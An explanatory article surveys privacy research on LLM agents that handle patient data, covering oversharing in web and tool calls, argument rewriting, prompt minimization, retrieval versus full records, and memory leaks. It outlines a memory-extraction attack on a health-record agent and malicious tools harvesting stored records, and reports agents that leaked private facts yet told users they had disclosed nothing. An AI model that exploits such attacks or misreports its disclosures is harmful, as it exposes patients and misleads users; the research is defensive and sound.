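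Many of the disclosures were also fairly harmless. In the search queries that Roh and colleagues compared, the models mostly left out health details but included lifestyle preferences, such as wanting a leather chair or a product that connects to a phone. The researchers label such preferences irrelevant unless the task strictly needs them, though a shopper who mentions wanting Bluetooth might want the agent to search for it. The study gives good evidence that clicks can disclose data, but weaker evidence about how much harm those disclosures do.

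In a small test with 13 fictional shoppers, GPT-4o's oversharing rate rose from 58.9 to 86.0 percent when it was told not to use irrelevant information. The researchers suggest that the instruction drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore.

Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked much better. Task success rose in seven of twelve settings, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell in one. AirGapAgent's filter, by contrast, made agents less useful. The results probably differ because Roh and colleagues had already decided which facts were irrelevant and checked by hand that the filter had removed them, while AirGapAgent's minimizer had to predict what the task would need. The gain also depends partly on the agents' own reports, because one of the browser programs lets the model declare whether it succeeded.

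*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested agents based on twelve recent models on sites built for the study whose purpose, unlike that of Amazon or eBay, was to collect sensitive data. The sites used simple designs with no hidden text or planted instructions. Leading agents still gave them sensitive data, even some that had been explicitly told not to. Classifiers meant to flag dangerous pages had difficulty detecting these sites.

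### The cost of a tool call

Many agents use tools directly instead of operating a website. Li and Xu wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal details and gave them to three older models. In one request, a user asked the agent to email a manager about taking a day off. All three models included the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs" in the email.

| Model | Calls with unneeded private data, standard prompt | With privacy instructions |
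| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

The privacy instructions included concrete examples, but they failed in every model for some kinds of request, such as searches about addiction and directions from a person's home to a rehabilitation clinic.

To compare ways of reducing such disclosures, Li and Xu define the privacy cost (PC) of a tool call:

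PC = Σ (S × E × N)

The sum covers every private item the program detects in the call's arguments. S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. Health information, financial data and direct identifiers score 4, while locations and ages score 3. E is exposure, which depends on who runs the tool: 0.2 for a program on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote service from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data protection contract, and 1.0 for an outside company without one. N, for necessity, is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't.

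In the paper's main example, a user asks for the weather forecast near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address. The service has no data protection contract and needs only a city.

| Item sent | Sensitivity | Exposure | Necessity | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the cancer hospital | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
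| Street address | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| ZIP code | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Original call** | | | | **10** |
| "New York, NY", after rewriting | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rewritten call** | | | | **0** |

The forecast is the same for the whole city, so the user loses nothing. If the weather company had signed a data protection contract, the original call would have scored 8.

The formula is useful for ranking methods but doesn't measure harm. Li and Xu tried 110 variations of the sensitivity and exposure weights, and ToolMinimize always ranked best among the methods that let tasks finish. But when three models rated how harmful 73 of the calls were, their ratings barely correlated with the formula's scores, partly because they rated nearly everything as serious. The formula also scores each item separately and adds the results. A patient's name and her diagnosis score 8 in total whether they go to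 two unrelated services or to the same one, although a service learns who has the disease only if it receives both.

### Rewriting the arguments

ToolMinimize runs between the agent and its tools. When the model proposes a call, the program looks for private items in the arguments, calculates the cost and checks the tool's schema, which is a description of the fields the tool accepts. It then rewrites the call using four operations:

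- removal deletes an optional field the tool doesn't need;
- generalization makes a value less precise, such as replacing a street address with a city;
- substitution puts in a made-up value of the right format, such as user@example.com;
- truncation shortens a value, such as cutting a nine-digit ZIP code to five digits.

A pre-execution gate or information-flow control would normally allow or block the weather query, while ToolMinimize can send a safer version. The difference matters when most calls contain something sensitive. Li and Xu compared their program with a checker that blocked any call carrying highly sensitive data to an outside tool, and only 3 percent of scenarios could finish under the checker. Substitution needs care in a clinic, though, because a patient wouldn't receive their appointment letter if the referral form had a made-up email address.

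Developers can choose what the program does when it can't rewrite a call. By default it fails closed, blocking the call and reporting an error. It can also fail open, sending the original call and logging the incident, or forward the call with a flag that asks the user to confirm it. For Lindt's appointment message, failing closed could mean that she never learns the new time, and failing open could reveal to the messaging company why she is coming. Asking the receptionist to confirm is safer than either if someone is there to answer.

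The basic version has a serious weakness with free text. Suppose the agent writes, "Your wound check with Dr. Amari is on Tuesday at 9:30." The messaging tool can't work without a message, so its schema marks the message field as necessary. ToolMinimize treats everything in that field as necessary, including the words "wound check", and gives the call a cost of 0. In Li and Xu's main test set, 18 of 73 calls, all of them emails or messages, had a cost of 0 for this reason.

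An optional step addresses this by asking GPT-4o whether each private item is essential to the task, then deleting the nonessential items from the text. In a later test, it reduced the measured cost of all 21 email and message calls to zero. The step adds about 0.8 seconds per call, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the basic version. It also sends the private items to the company that runs GPT-4o.

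### How far the results can be trusted

Li and Xu ran 90 scenarios through GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which produced 307 tool calls. The basic version of ToolMinimize reduced the total privacy cost by 81.2 to 92.0 percent, depending on the model, and the extra step raised the reduction to between 85.1 and 95.6 percent. Every rewritten call had the right format and kept the fields marked as necessary.

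A tool call can remain valid after ToolMinimize rewrites it but no longer do what the user needs. When 20 tasks were run against simulated tools, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four asked for maps or directions, and ToolMinimize had removed the addresses. These requests need the address, which is also the sensitive item, so no rewriting rule can fully protect it and still give the user the right map or route.

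The researchers wrote the 90 scenarios, the labels for what was necessary and the special rules for common tools such as calendars and maps, which favors their program. But two language models that relabelled 35 of the calls found more private data than the researchers had, so the labels don't seem to exaggerate the problem. On 50 scenarios that the rules weren't written for, the program cut the cost by 89.1 percent but kept all the necessary data in only 60 percent of them.

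The program also works best when each tool's schema states the minimum data the tool needs. When a schema doesn't, as is the case for most, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and optional fields as unnecessary. This rule still reduced the cost by 79.0 percent on 25 real tools that had no such annotations. However, an optional field can be essential. For example, a form for ordering a scan might list "allergies" as optional because many patients have none, but the field is essential for patients who do.

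Li and Xu estimate that annotating a tool takes 5 to 15 minutes. If the company that runs the tool annotates it, the company decides how much data it will receive, and it may want more. ToolMinimize flags any schema that marks every field as necessary, but a company could presumably avoid the flag by leaving one field unmarked. A clinic would do better to write its own annotations, which could follow the standard protocols that HIPAA already requires for routine disclosures.

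The classifier that finds private items is the weakest part. The basic version detects only 43.5 percent of direct identifiers. Adding a model that recognizes names raises this to 73.9 percent and takes about 26 milliseconds more. The reported reductions in cost count only the items that the program detected, so they overstate the actual protection. If an agent sent ten unnecessary identifiers, the basic version would typically find and remove four, then report a complete success while the other six went through. A clinic could partly fix this by using an ordinary program to search outgoing tool calls for the exact patient names, phone numbers and record numbers it already has on file.

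*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) describes a newer system that checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether it may go to that recipient. The system then releases the value, withholds it or, in some uncertain cases, asks the user to confirm. In tests on travel, shopping and healthcare tasks, prompts alone reduced unauthorized disclosure but also substantially lowered task success.

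### What the agent has already read

Trimming a tool call keeps unneeded patient data from the company that receives the call, but doesn't remove that data from the model's context. If the scheduling agent had opened Lindt's whole chart, ToolMinimize could keep her diagnosis out of the text message, but the chart would still be in the context.

Data in the context can also affect choices that contain no private text. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read a private fact on one website and then did a task on another. The second site offered options for particular groups and a general option that worked equally well. For example, an agent learned that the user belonged to a trade union, then had to register her for a community event either through the union or as an individual. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website.

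Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the option that matched the private fact in 61.1 percent of sessions. Agents that hadn't visited the first site chose the general option 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 31.2 percent for those that had. The models were more careful with some facts than others and rarely revealed which health provider held a user's records. In about a third of sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

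These were simple test sites, and on a real one the specialized option might serve the user better. Still, argument rewriting can't easily prevent the kind of disclosure the experiment found. Suppose a clinic's agent books a patient's transport on a site with a page for dialysis patients and a general page. The agent has read the chart, so it clicks on the dialysis page. The click contains no diagnosis for ToolMinimize to remove, but the transport company can infer one from it.

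Leaks were less common when the agent hadn't needed the private fact for its first task. The average effect of reading the fact on the agent's choice was 70.7 when the first task required the fact and 32.0 when it didn't, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (the maximum effect). Shahriar and colleagues suggest carrying forward only what the next task needs, though they haven't tested this. The clinic could give the transport agent a new context with only the pickup address, the time and any need for a wheelchair, so it would have no diagnosis to act on.

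## How much of a prompt can be removed before the answer gets worse

A company that books transport doesn't need a diagnosis, but it is harder to say which facts a model needs to answer a medical question. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (October 2025), Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li searched for the least revealing version of a prompt that still produced a good answer. GPT-5 could do without 96 percent of the personal details in a set of medical exam questions. Studies of patients' histories support more caution. Models often do about as well with a well-chosen part of a record as with all of it, but they miss facts when the answer is spread over many visits.

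### The least revealing prompt that still works

The method starts with a prompt in which GPT-4o has marked the personal details, such as names, places, ages and health information. The search can retain each detail, abstract it or redact it. Abstracting makes a detail vaguer, so that "New York" becomes "a city in the U.S." Redacting replaces it with a placeholder. The aim is to:

maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

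Here x is the original prompt, a is the list of choices for its details, and τ(x; a) is the prompt after those changes. Priv measures how private the changed prompt is. F is the model that answers, and R replaces any placeholders in the answer with the original details. Util measures the quality of the result, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. The formula selects the most private prompt that still produces a result of at least that quality.

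In the experiments, an answer to a multiple-choice question passes only if the model chooses the correct option in all five runs. For an open-ended prompt, the new answer passes if GPT-4o judges that it covers all the key points of the model's answer to the original prompt.

Privacy has no numerical score, so a small model compares two versions of a prompt and picks the more private one. It agreed with human raters on 71 percent of pairs, and on 89 percent of the pairs where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed with each other. The raters agreed less than that on more than half of the pairs, so "least revealing" is partly a matter of opinion.

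The search has four steps:

1. Redact each detail on its own, then abstract it on its own, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If both versions fail, retain that detail permanently.
2. Redact everything else, or abstract it if redaction failed in step 1, and put this version in a queue.
3. Take the most private version from the queue and test it. If it passes, stop.
4. If it fails, add new versions to the queue, each with one detail made one step more specific, and return to step 3.

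A prompt with n details has up to 3ⁿ versions. The medical questions contain about nine details each, so one question can have nearly 20,000 versions.

### A medical prompt with three details

Suppose Dr. Amari asks a model: "A bus driver has strep throat. Her throat swelled shut after amoxicillin in 2019, and her allergist told her to avoid all penicillins. Should she take amoxicillin, azithromycin or ciprofloxacin?" The correct answer is azithromycin, because amoxicillin is a penicillin and ciprofloxacin is a poor choice for strep throat.

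In step 1, the model still answers correctly when any one of the three details is missing, because her job is irrelevant and the allergy can be inferred from either the reaction or the advice. The search therefore starts with all three redacted. The results below are illustrative.

| Job | Reaction | Advice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redacted | Redacted | Redacted | Amoxicillin, fail |
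| "a worker" | Redacted | Redacted | Amoxicillin, fail |
| Redacted | Redacted | "avoid some medicines" | Azithromycin in three runs of five, fail |
| Redacted | "a bad reaction to a drug" | Redacted | Azithromycin in four runs of five, fail |
| Redacted | Redacted | "avoid all penicillins" | Azithromycin in five runs of five, pass |

The search would also try other vague combinations before the last row, and the example assumes they fail. The final prompt keeps the allergist's advice and drops the job and the reaction.

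Judging details one at a time can remove too much. In the example, the reaction and the advice each look unnecessary, because the model can do the task without one as long as it has the other. A filter that removed both for that reason would lead the model to recommend a drug that could kill the patient.

How much can be removed also depends on the options. Doctors often prescribe cephalexin after a mild reaction to penicillin but avoid it after a severe one. If cephalexin were one of the options, the search would probably have to keep some description of the reaction.

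### What the nine models could do without

Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer 533 prompts from four datasets. ShareGPT and WildChat contain people's conversations with chatbots. MedQA and CaseHOLD contain multiple-choice questions about medicine and law. The models are all well behind current ones.

On the chatbot conversations, the search could redact 85.7 percent of details for GPT-5 and abstract another 8.6 percent. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, the search could redact only 19.3 percent and had to retain 69.7 percent.

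The next table covers the 108 MedQA questions, which contain 976 details. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which each model had to choose an action for every detail without a search.

| Model | Redacted by search | Retained by search | Redacted by model's own choice | Abstracted by model's own choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 98.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 97.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 93.4% |
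| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 1.4% | 54.6% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.0% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 89.4% | 8.3% | 27.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 4.1% | 0% | 99.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 75.8% | 12.7% | 54.9% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 14.7% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.5% | 57.7% | no usable output | no usable output |

The researchers conclude that more capable models tolerate more redaction. GPT-5 tolerated much more than the smallest model, but the models in between don't consistently follow this pattern. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, needed as little of the prompt as GPT-5, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed more than a Qwen model with 7 billion.

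In MedQA, 743 of the 976 details are health information, and GPT-5 could do without 709 (95 percent) of those. That share is also surprisingly high, since a doctor without those details would normally struggle to diagnose the case.

The selection of questions explains part of this. The researchers kept only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times, so that any later failure would be due to the missing details. This control is sensible, but questions that even the 0.5-billion-parameter model gets right every time are probably easy. Models may also have seen these public exam questions in training, a possibility the paper leaves for future work.

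Multiple-choice options give away information too. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on questions about particular patients without showing them any of the patients' notes. The models still chose the right option 51 to 59 percent of the time. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, they scored below 10 for correctness, compared with 68 to 76 when they had all the notes. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make patient data look much less necessary than it is.

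### Predicting the minimum without a search

When Zhou and colleagues had the models choose whether to redact, abstract or keep each detail, most tended to abstract details that they could have redacted. GPT-4.1 abstracted nearly everything, although the prompt stated that redaction gave stronger protection. On medical questions, however, the two Claude models left 71 and 90 percent of details unchanged.

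Abstraction reveals somewhat more than redaction. From the minimized prompts, two other models recovered 5.6 percent of abstracted details and 2.7 percent of redacted ones in MedQA, and 14.9 and 5.1 percent in ShareGPT.

The paper classifies nearly all of the MedQA predictions as oversharing because they revealed more than the search had shown GPT-5 to need. It suggests that models may be unable to identify what information they need. That is a fair reading for names and places, but keeping detail about symptoms may be good judgment, since a model that deleted 95 percent of a real patient's symptoms before answering would be dangerous. The search found those deletions harmless only by checking each answer against an answer key.

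The search doesn't always find the minimum. On the chatbot conversations, a meaningful share of predictions hid more than the search result for GPT-5 did and still passed.

A passing result is less certain on open-ended prompts, because a model judges whether anything important is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs for automated judges on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one flawed. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when it contained added or altered facts, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it left something out, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. The judging task in the prompt search is easier because the judge is given a reference answer, but it could still approve an answer that omits a fact.

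### The argument for the full record

Many clinicians would object to starting from an empty prompt and adding facts until the answer passes. A doctor reads a chart partly to find things she didn't know to ask about. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for organizing patient records for AI systems, makes this argument about retrieval, in which a program selects the passages of a record that best match a question. Those passages can match the question but be clinically incomplete, and a model that receives only part of a record can still write a coherent answer. For example, a search for "blood pressure" might return a year of readings and miss the note that the patient has stopped taking her pills.

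The best evidence for this argument comes from *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026), which turned the hospital records of 385 patients into conversations between patient and clinician, then asked four models 6,271 questions about them. The models received each patient's history in different forms.

| What the model received | Accuracy across the four models |
| --- | --- |
| The full history | 63.0 to 70.6% |
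| The five visits most relevant to the question | 60.4 to 69.7% |
| A table of events at each visit | 58.4 to 59.6% |
| Facts or notes saved by an agent's memory system | 50.8 to 55.9% |
| A 500-token summary, or the last visit only | 41.6 to 49.5% |

All four models were most accurate with the full history. Retrieval was one to four percentage points less accurate, but it returned five complete visits, which may be most of the record for some patients.

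Summaries did much worse because they dropped the connections between facts. A small test added sentences stating that a physician had linked a finding to a diagnosis, such as an abnormal lab result to kidney disease. Models given the summaries recovered none of the 19 links. The summaries and memory systems had usually kept the lab result but not what the physician concluded from it. A summary can therefore remove the connection a doctor needs while keeping the sensitive facts it links.

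The one clear disadvantage of the full history was that models were more likely to answer when the record didn't contain the answer. They correctly declined 76.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for models that saw only the last visit. The extra material seems to have made them more likely to invent a plausible answer.

### Retrieved excerpts compared with long records

Other studies find little or no loss from retrieval when it selects the right passages. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on notes from real hospital stays, with 200 stays for each of three tasks. The models had to list the imaging scans, the antibiotics given for an infection, and the main diagnoses. The table shows F1 scores for OpenAI's o4-mini. F1 combines the share of correct items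 found with the share of listed items that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Latest notes, up to 8,000 tokens | 60 retrieved passages, up to 8,000 tokens | Latest notes, up to 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaging scans, with dates | 22.2 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Names of antibiotics | 67.1 | 80.1 | 77.5 |
| Main diagnoses | 41.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |

On the imaging task, the choice of passages mattered far more than the amount of text. Retrieval more than tripled the score without using more tokens, while using sixteen times as much text added only 3.5 points. Diagnosis scores barely changed, which Myers and colleagues think may reflect the limits of the task or the scoring.

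When retrieval returned 20 passages instead of 60, it missed useful information about 32 percent of the antibiotics. But even a "full record" usually contains only what one organization holds. For 22 percent of the antibiotics, the hospital's complete notes lacked the facts needed for the right answer, most often because the patient had been transferred from another hospital.

Narrow tasks may benefit from less text. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* (2025) compared three ways of extracting 18 variables from 20,000 clinical notes. Giving the model the whole note used 6,100 tokens on average and had an F1 score of 0.79. Retrieval by similarity of meaning used 3,800 tokens and scored 0.86. Retrieval based on the medical terms in the note used 1,100 tokens and scored 0.90.

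Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, also found an advantage for retrieval, but one model's failures inflated it. They compared histories averaging 35,000 tokens with selections of at most 7,000. On questions that the history could answer, the best retrieval method averaged 63.1 percent and the full history 44.8 percent. One of the four models failed to produce a valid answer to 821 of 1,000 questions when given the full history. Without that model, the averages are 61.8 and 57.4 percent. All four models were also small, and small models tend to have more trouble with long texts.

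Which approach works better also depends on the type of question. AlMannaa and colleagues compared retrieval with the full notes on 185 questions about patients with long records. For questions about a patient's condition or discharge instructions, retrieval gave the better answer 62 percent of the time and the full notes 28 percent. For questions about changes over time, the full notes were better 54 percent of the time and retrieval 37 percent. Only 41 questions were about changes over time, so this difference is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that isolated excerpts make a sequence of events harder to follow.

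### Where models leave facts out

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck et al., 2026) is the most realistic of these comparisons. The researchers wrote 508 questions with a model, had physicians check them, and tested nine models on real notes from Stanford's hospitals. The patients had a median of 400 notes. Retrieval by meaning matched or exceeded filling the context window with recent notes, and used 69 percent fewer tokens.

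The main failure under both approaches was leaving out facts. Claude Opus 4.7 with recent notes did best, including 78 percent of the facts in the reference answers. Invented facts were rare, since 99.2 percent of the facts in a sample of answers matched the patient's record. The share of facts found would be somewhat higher if the scoring accepted other valid interpretations of a question, but some facts were still missing.

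Giving a model more text sometimes caused it to omit information. One patient had a kidney infection, and the doctor asked about her most recent urinary tract infection. Given recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 confused separate admissions and left out the bacterium and which antibiotics would work against it. It found both with retrieval. In another case, given a long run of recent notes, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a patient's episodes of pancreatitis in 2020 and May 2022 but missed admissions in June and August 2022, when the usual blood marker was normal. The omission could mislead a doctor about the cause of the patient's new pain.

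Every method found a smaller share of the facts when a question required facts from several visits. Compared with simpler questions, the share was 12 percentage points lower with recent notes, 13 points lower with retrieval by meaning, and 20 points lower when an agent ran its own searches. The agent could search only by keyword, so a better search tool might help. Still, an agent that decides what to look up may miss facts it needs because it reads less.

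These results weaken the case for sending the whole chart by default, but they don't show that excerpts are safe. Cahoon and colleagues count every fact equally, so a method that misses an allergy could score the same as one that misses an old cough. The comparison also tests only how much clinical text a model needs, so it gives no reason to include passport numbers or home addresses. Lee and colleagues found no general improvement in clinical answers when agents looked up identifiers.

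### Whether better models shrink the legal minimum

If a new model can do the same job with fewer facts, a clinic has less justification under HIPAA for sending it more. By that reasoning, the minimum necessary would shrink as models improve, and a role policy written for an older model could allow more data than a newer one needs.

The reasoning is sound for data that a better model doesn't use. A weak model might need a patient's full notes, while a stronger one might need only a short list of findings. But a model can also need less data because it fills gaps with what is typical. If it guesses a diagnosis from two symptoms and the answer options, it will be right about most patients but wrong about the unusual ones. Treatment is meant to help the particular patient, so a fact that could change her care is necessary even if the model would usually guess correctly without it.

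The minimum also depends on the model and the setting. A clinic that trimmed its prompts for Mistral Small and then switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have removed details the new model needed. A weaker model that needs more data can still be the more private choice if it runs on the clinic's own computer, because it sends nothing to a vendor.

A clinic can't use the search as a privacy filter in daily work. To test an open-ended prompt, the search needs the model's answer to the original, so it has to send the model the full prompt. In step 1 it also sends versions with only one detail changed. A vendor that hosts the model therefore receives every detail before any are removed, as with a hosted minimizer. For a multiple-choice question, the search needs an answer key instead of the original answer, but a doctor who already had the key wouldn't need to ask the model.

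Exam questions are also a poor guide to patient charts. An exam writer has already picked a few relevant facts and put them in one paragraph. A chart contains years of repeated, outdated and contradictory notes, and nobody has marked which ones matter. A model could probably do without an even larger share of a chart, but searching through thousands of details to find what can be removed would be impractical, and a missing fact would be much harder to notice.

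The search is more useful for preparation. A clinic could run it on made-up patients for each type of task, including unusual cases, and use the results to draft its field lists, keeping allergies and other safety information even if the model passed without them. The evidence supports sending short excerpts when the task is to list a patient's scans, and much more of the clinical history, without the patient's name, when the task is to explain how an illness has changed over several years.

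## Patient data kept in an agent's memory

A clinic can send an agent only the excerpts it needs for a task and still lose control of them if the agent saves them to memory. Agent memory carries information from finished tasks into later ones, which may have a different purpose or user. Researchers have extracted other people's requests from a health-record agent's memory, and have recovered health facts from consumer assistants two days after deleting the chats and saved memories. Separate memory stores, expiry dates and notes without identifiers each prevent some of these leaks.

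### How agent memory works

The language model itself doesn't change when an agent remembers something. An ordinary program saves text outside the model and later puts it back into the context window:

1. Writing: after a task, the program saves a record of it. This may be the user's request and the agent's solution, a summary, or a short fact about the user.
2. Indexing: the program usually converts the record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
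3. Retrieval: when a new request arrives, the program scores the stored records by their similarity to it and selects the few with the highest scores.
4. Reinsertion: the program adds those records to the context window, alongside the instructions and the new request.

The program retrieves the k stored records most similar to the new request, whether or not the task requires them. Suppose the clinic's agent saved a note after the insurance appeal: "Rosa Lindt, back pain, six weeks of physical therapy, MRI denied." The appeal needed every item in that note. When the receptionist later asks the agent to move Lindt's wound check, the note scores highly because it and the request both contain her name. The program then adds her back pain to the agent's context, although the agent doesn't need that information to move the appointment.

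An agent may also search its memory several times during one task. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which the program searches again after each tool call, using the tool's output as the search text. A memory can therefore enter the context even if it has little to do with the user's request.

Some assistants skip the search and put all the saved facts at the start of every conversation. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this design with ten fictional people, each with about 147 stored facts. On average, a task such as writing to a landlord or a doctor required sharing about 7 of those facts. About 84 were inappropriate to share, and the rest were ambiguous.

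Reuse can also help people. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI's personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, describes asking ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT added a fifth based on lab results she had uploaded earlier. If ChatGPT had discarded the results after their first use, it would have had no basis for adding the fifth.

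### Extracting other users' requests

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether one user could make an agent reveal what other users had asked. One of its two targets was EHRAgent, which lets clinicians question electronic health records in plain language and writes code to find the answers. The other was RAP, an online shopping agent. Both ran on GPT-4o and had 200 records in memory, each containing a past request and the agent's solution. The requests in EHRAgent's memory came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records.

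The simulated attacker could only send requests to the agent, without seeing its memory or internal workings. These requests were worded to make the agent output the records it had just retrieved. With 30 requests, the attacker recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. A clinician's question about treating a patient's condition can reveal that condition, so the stored requests are sensitive even without the answers.

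About 83 percent of the attacker's requests made EHRAgent reveal everything it had retrieved. The attack recovered only a quarter of the memory, mainly because different requests often retrieved the same records. EHRAgent retrieved four records per request, so 30 requests could have retrieved 120 different records, but they retrieved only 55.

The amount recovered depended on how the agent matched requests to records. EHRAgent originally used edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, while RAP compared embeddings. The researchers tried both methods on both agents, sending 30 attacking requests each time.

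| Matching method | Agent | Recovered from 50 records | Recovered from 200 records | Recovered from 500 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit distance | EHRAgent | 31 | 50 | 59 |
| Edit distance | RAP | 23 | 46 | 63 |
| Embeddings (MiniLM) | EHRAgent | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Embeddings (MiniLM) | RAP | 18 | 26 | 34 |

A larger memory generally leaked more records but a smaller share of the total. Retrieving more records per request also increased the leak, while changing the embedding model had only a slight effect. Matching by embeddings reduced the leak but isn't a reliable defense, because an attacker who has worked out the matching method can reach more of the memory. On RAP with embeddings, 50 requests retrieved 84 different records when the attacker knew the method, compared with 35 when the attacker didn't.

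The models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The bigger limitation is that all users shared one memory, and the researchers acknowledge that separating users would restrict the attack. Still, a clinic might share memory so its agent can learn from everyone's work. A receptionist who isn't allowed to see psychiatric notes could then retrieve Dr. Amari's questions about a patient's antidepressants, and the clinic's role policy for the chart wouldn't prevent it.

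### Leaks from memory that belongs to one user

Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and others tie each memory to a single user, which blocks the attack on shared memory. In July 2026, Gao and colleagues showed that stored data can still leak through tool calls. An agent can include recalled facts in a call, so the company that runs the tool may receive them. In simulations with agents based on GPT-5 mini, a malicious tool obtained 80.0 percent of a user's stored records with no limit on how often the user triggered it, and 47.0 percent after 20 triggers.

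These figures are for a deliberate attack by a tool's developer, not ordinary use. A clinic can reduce the risk by connecting only tools it has vetted, but if a tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change how it behaves after the clinic has approved it. If users log in to the tool, the developer may also be able to link the records to named people.

Gao and colleagues point out that even a non-malicious tool can receive more data than it needs. For example, an agent that books a medical appointment may send health conditions from its memory to the booking service. A program like ToolMinimize could remove some of these facts from the tool call, though the weaknesses that Li and Xu found with free text would still apply.

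### Stored facts in the wrong setting

An assistant can also reveal a stored fact to the wrong person while doing what its user asked. To measure this, Mireshghallah and colleagues had models write messages to recipients such as employers, landlords and insurers. GPT-5 labelled which facts were necessary for each message and which were inappropriate, answering as people with three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels that all three agreed on, so the test focuses on clear cases.

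Each model wrote every message five times. The first column of figures shows the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a setting where they were inappropriate. All of these models are much less capable than current ones.

| Model | Facts wrongly revealed at least once | Necessary facts shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
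| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

One message told a financial aid office the date a man's doctor had increased his blood pressure medication. Another told a bank's loan officer how much weight the applicant had lost. Models often found the right subject but chose the wrong details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7 percent of the financial facts it needed and 14.3 percent of the financial facts it didn't need.

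The first column counts a fact as leaked after a single disclosure, so the figures grow with use. If each message independently has probability p of revealing a fact, the probability that at least one of n messages reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1 percent risk per message becomes a 33 percent risk over 40 messages. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40. Part of that increase is built into the measure, which can't fall as tasks are added, but counting this way makes sense because a user can't take back a disclosure.

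A further test gives better evidence that the stored data cause wrongful disclosures. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added ones that were inappropriate to share. Wrongful disclosures rose steadily, while the share of necessary facts included in its messages stayed the same.

Instructions to protect privacy made GPT-5 share fewer inappropriate facts, but also fewer necessary ones. Letting a model reason before writing helped with little downside. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen model to judge each disclosure by its setting reduced the share of facts it wrongly revealed after 48 tasks from about 26 percent to less than 5 percent.

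GPT-5 wrote the benchmark's labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have favored it. The judge counts a fact only if a message states it in full, so it misses hints. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also reports that much of the released data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) looked for similar leaks in commercial products. They created accounts for two fictional people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, and revealed 83 kinds of personal fact while asking for help with everyday tasks. Although they never asked the assistants to remember anything, ChatGPT stored 81 percent of the facts, including 91 percent of those about health. Claude stored the fewest, 31 percent.

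In a small demonstration, the researchers prompted Gemini to email an outside address, as an attacker or careless user might. Gemini included the stored fact being tested in 31.9 percent of cases, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. The leaked facts included heavy drinking and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. The other assistants didn't send emails on their own in these tests, so they can't be compared with Gemini here.

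### What remains after deletion

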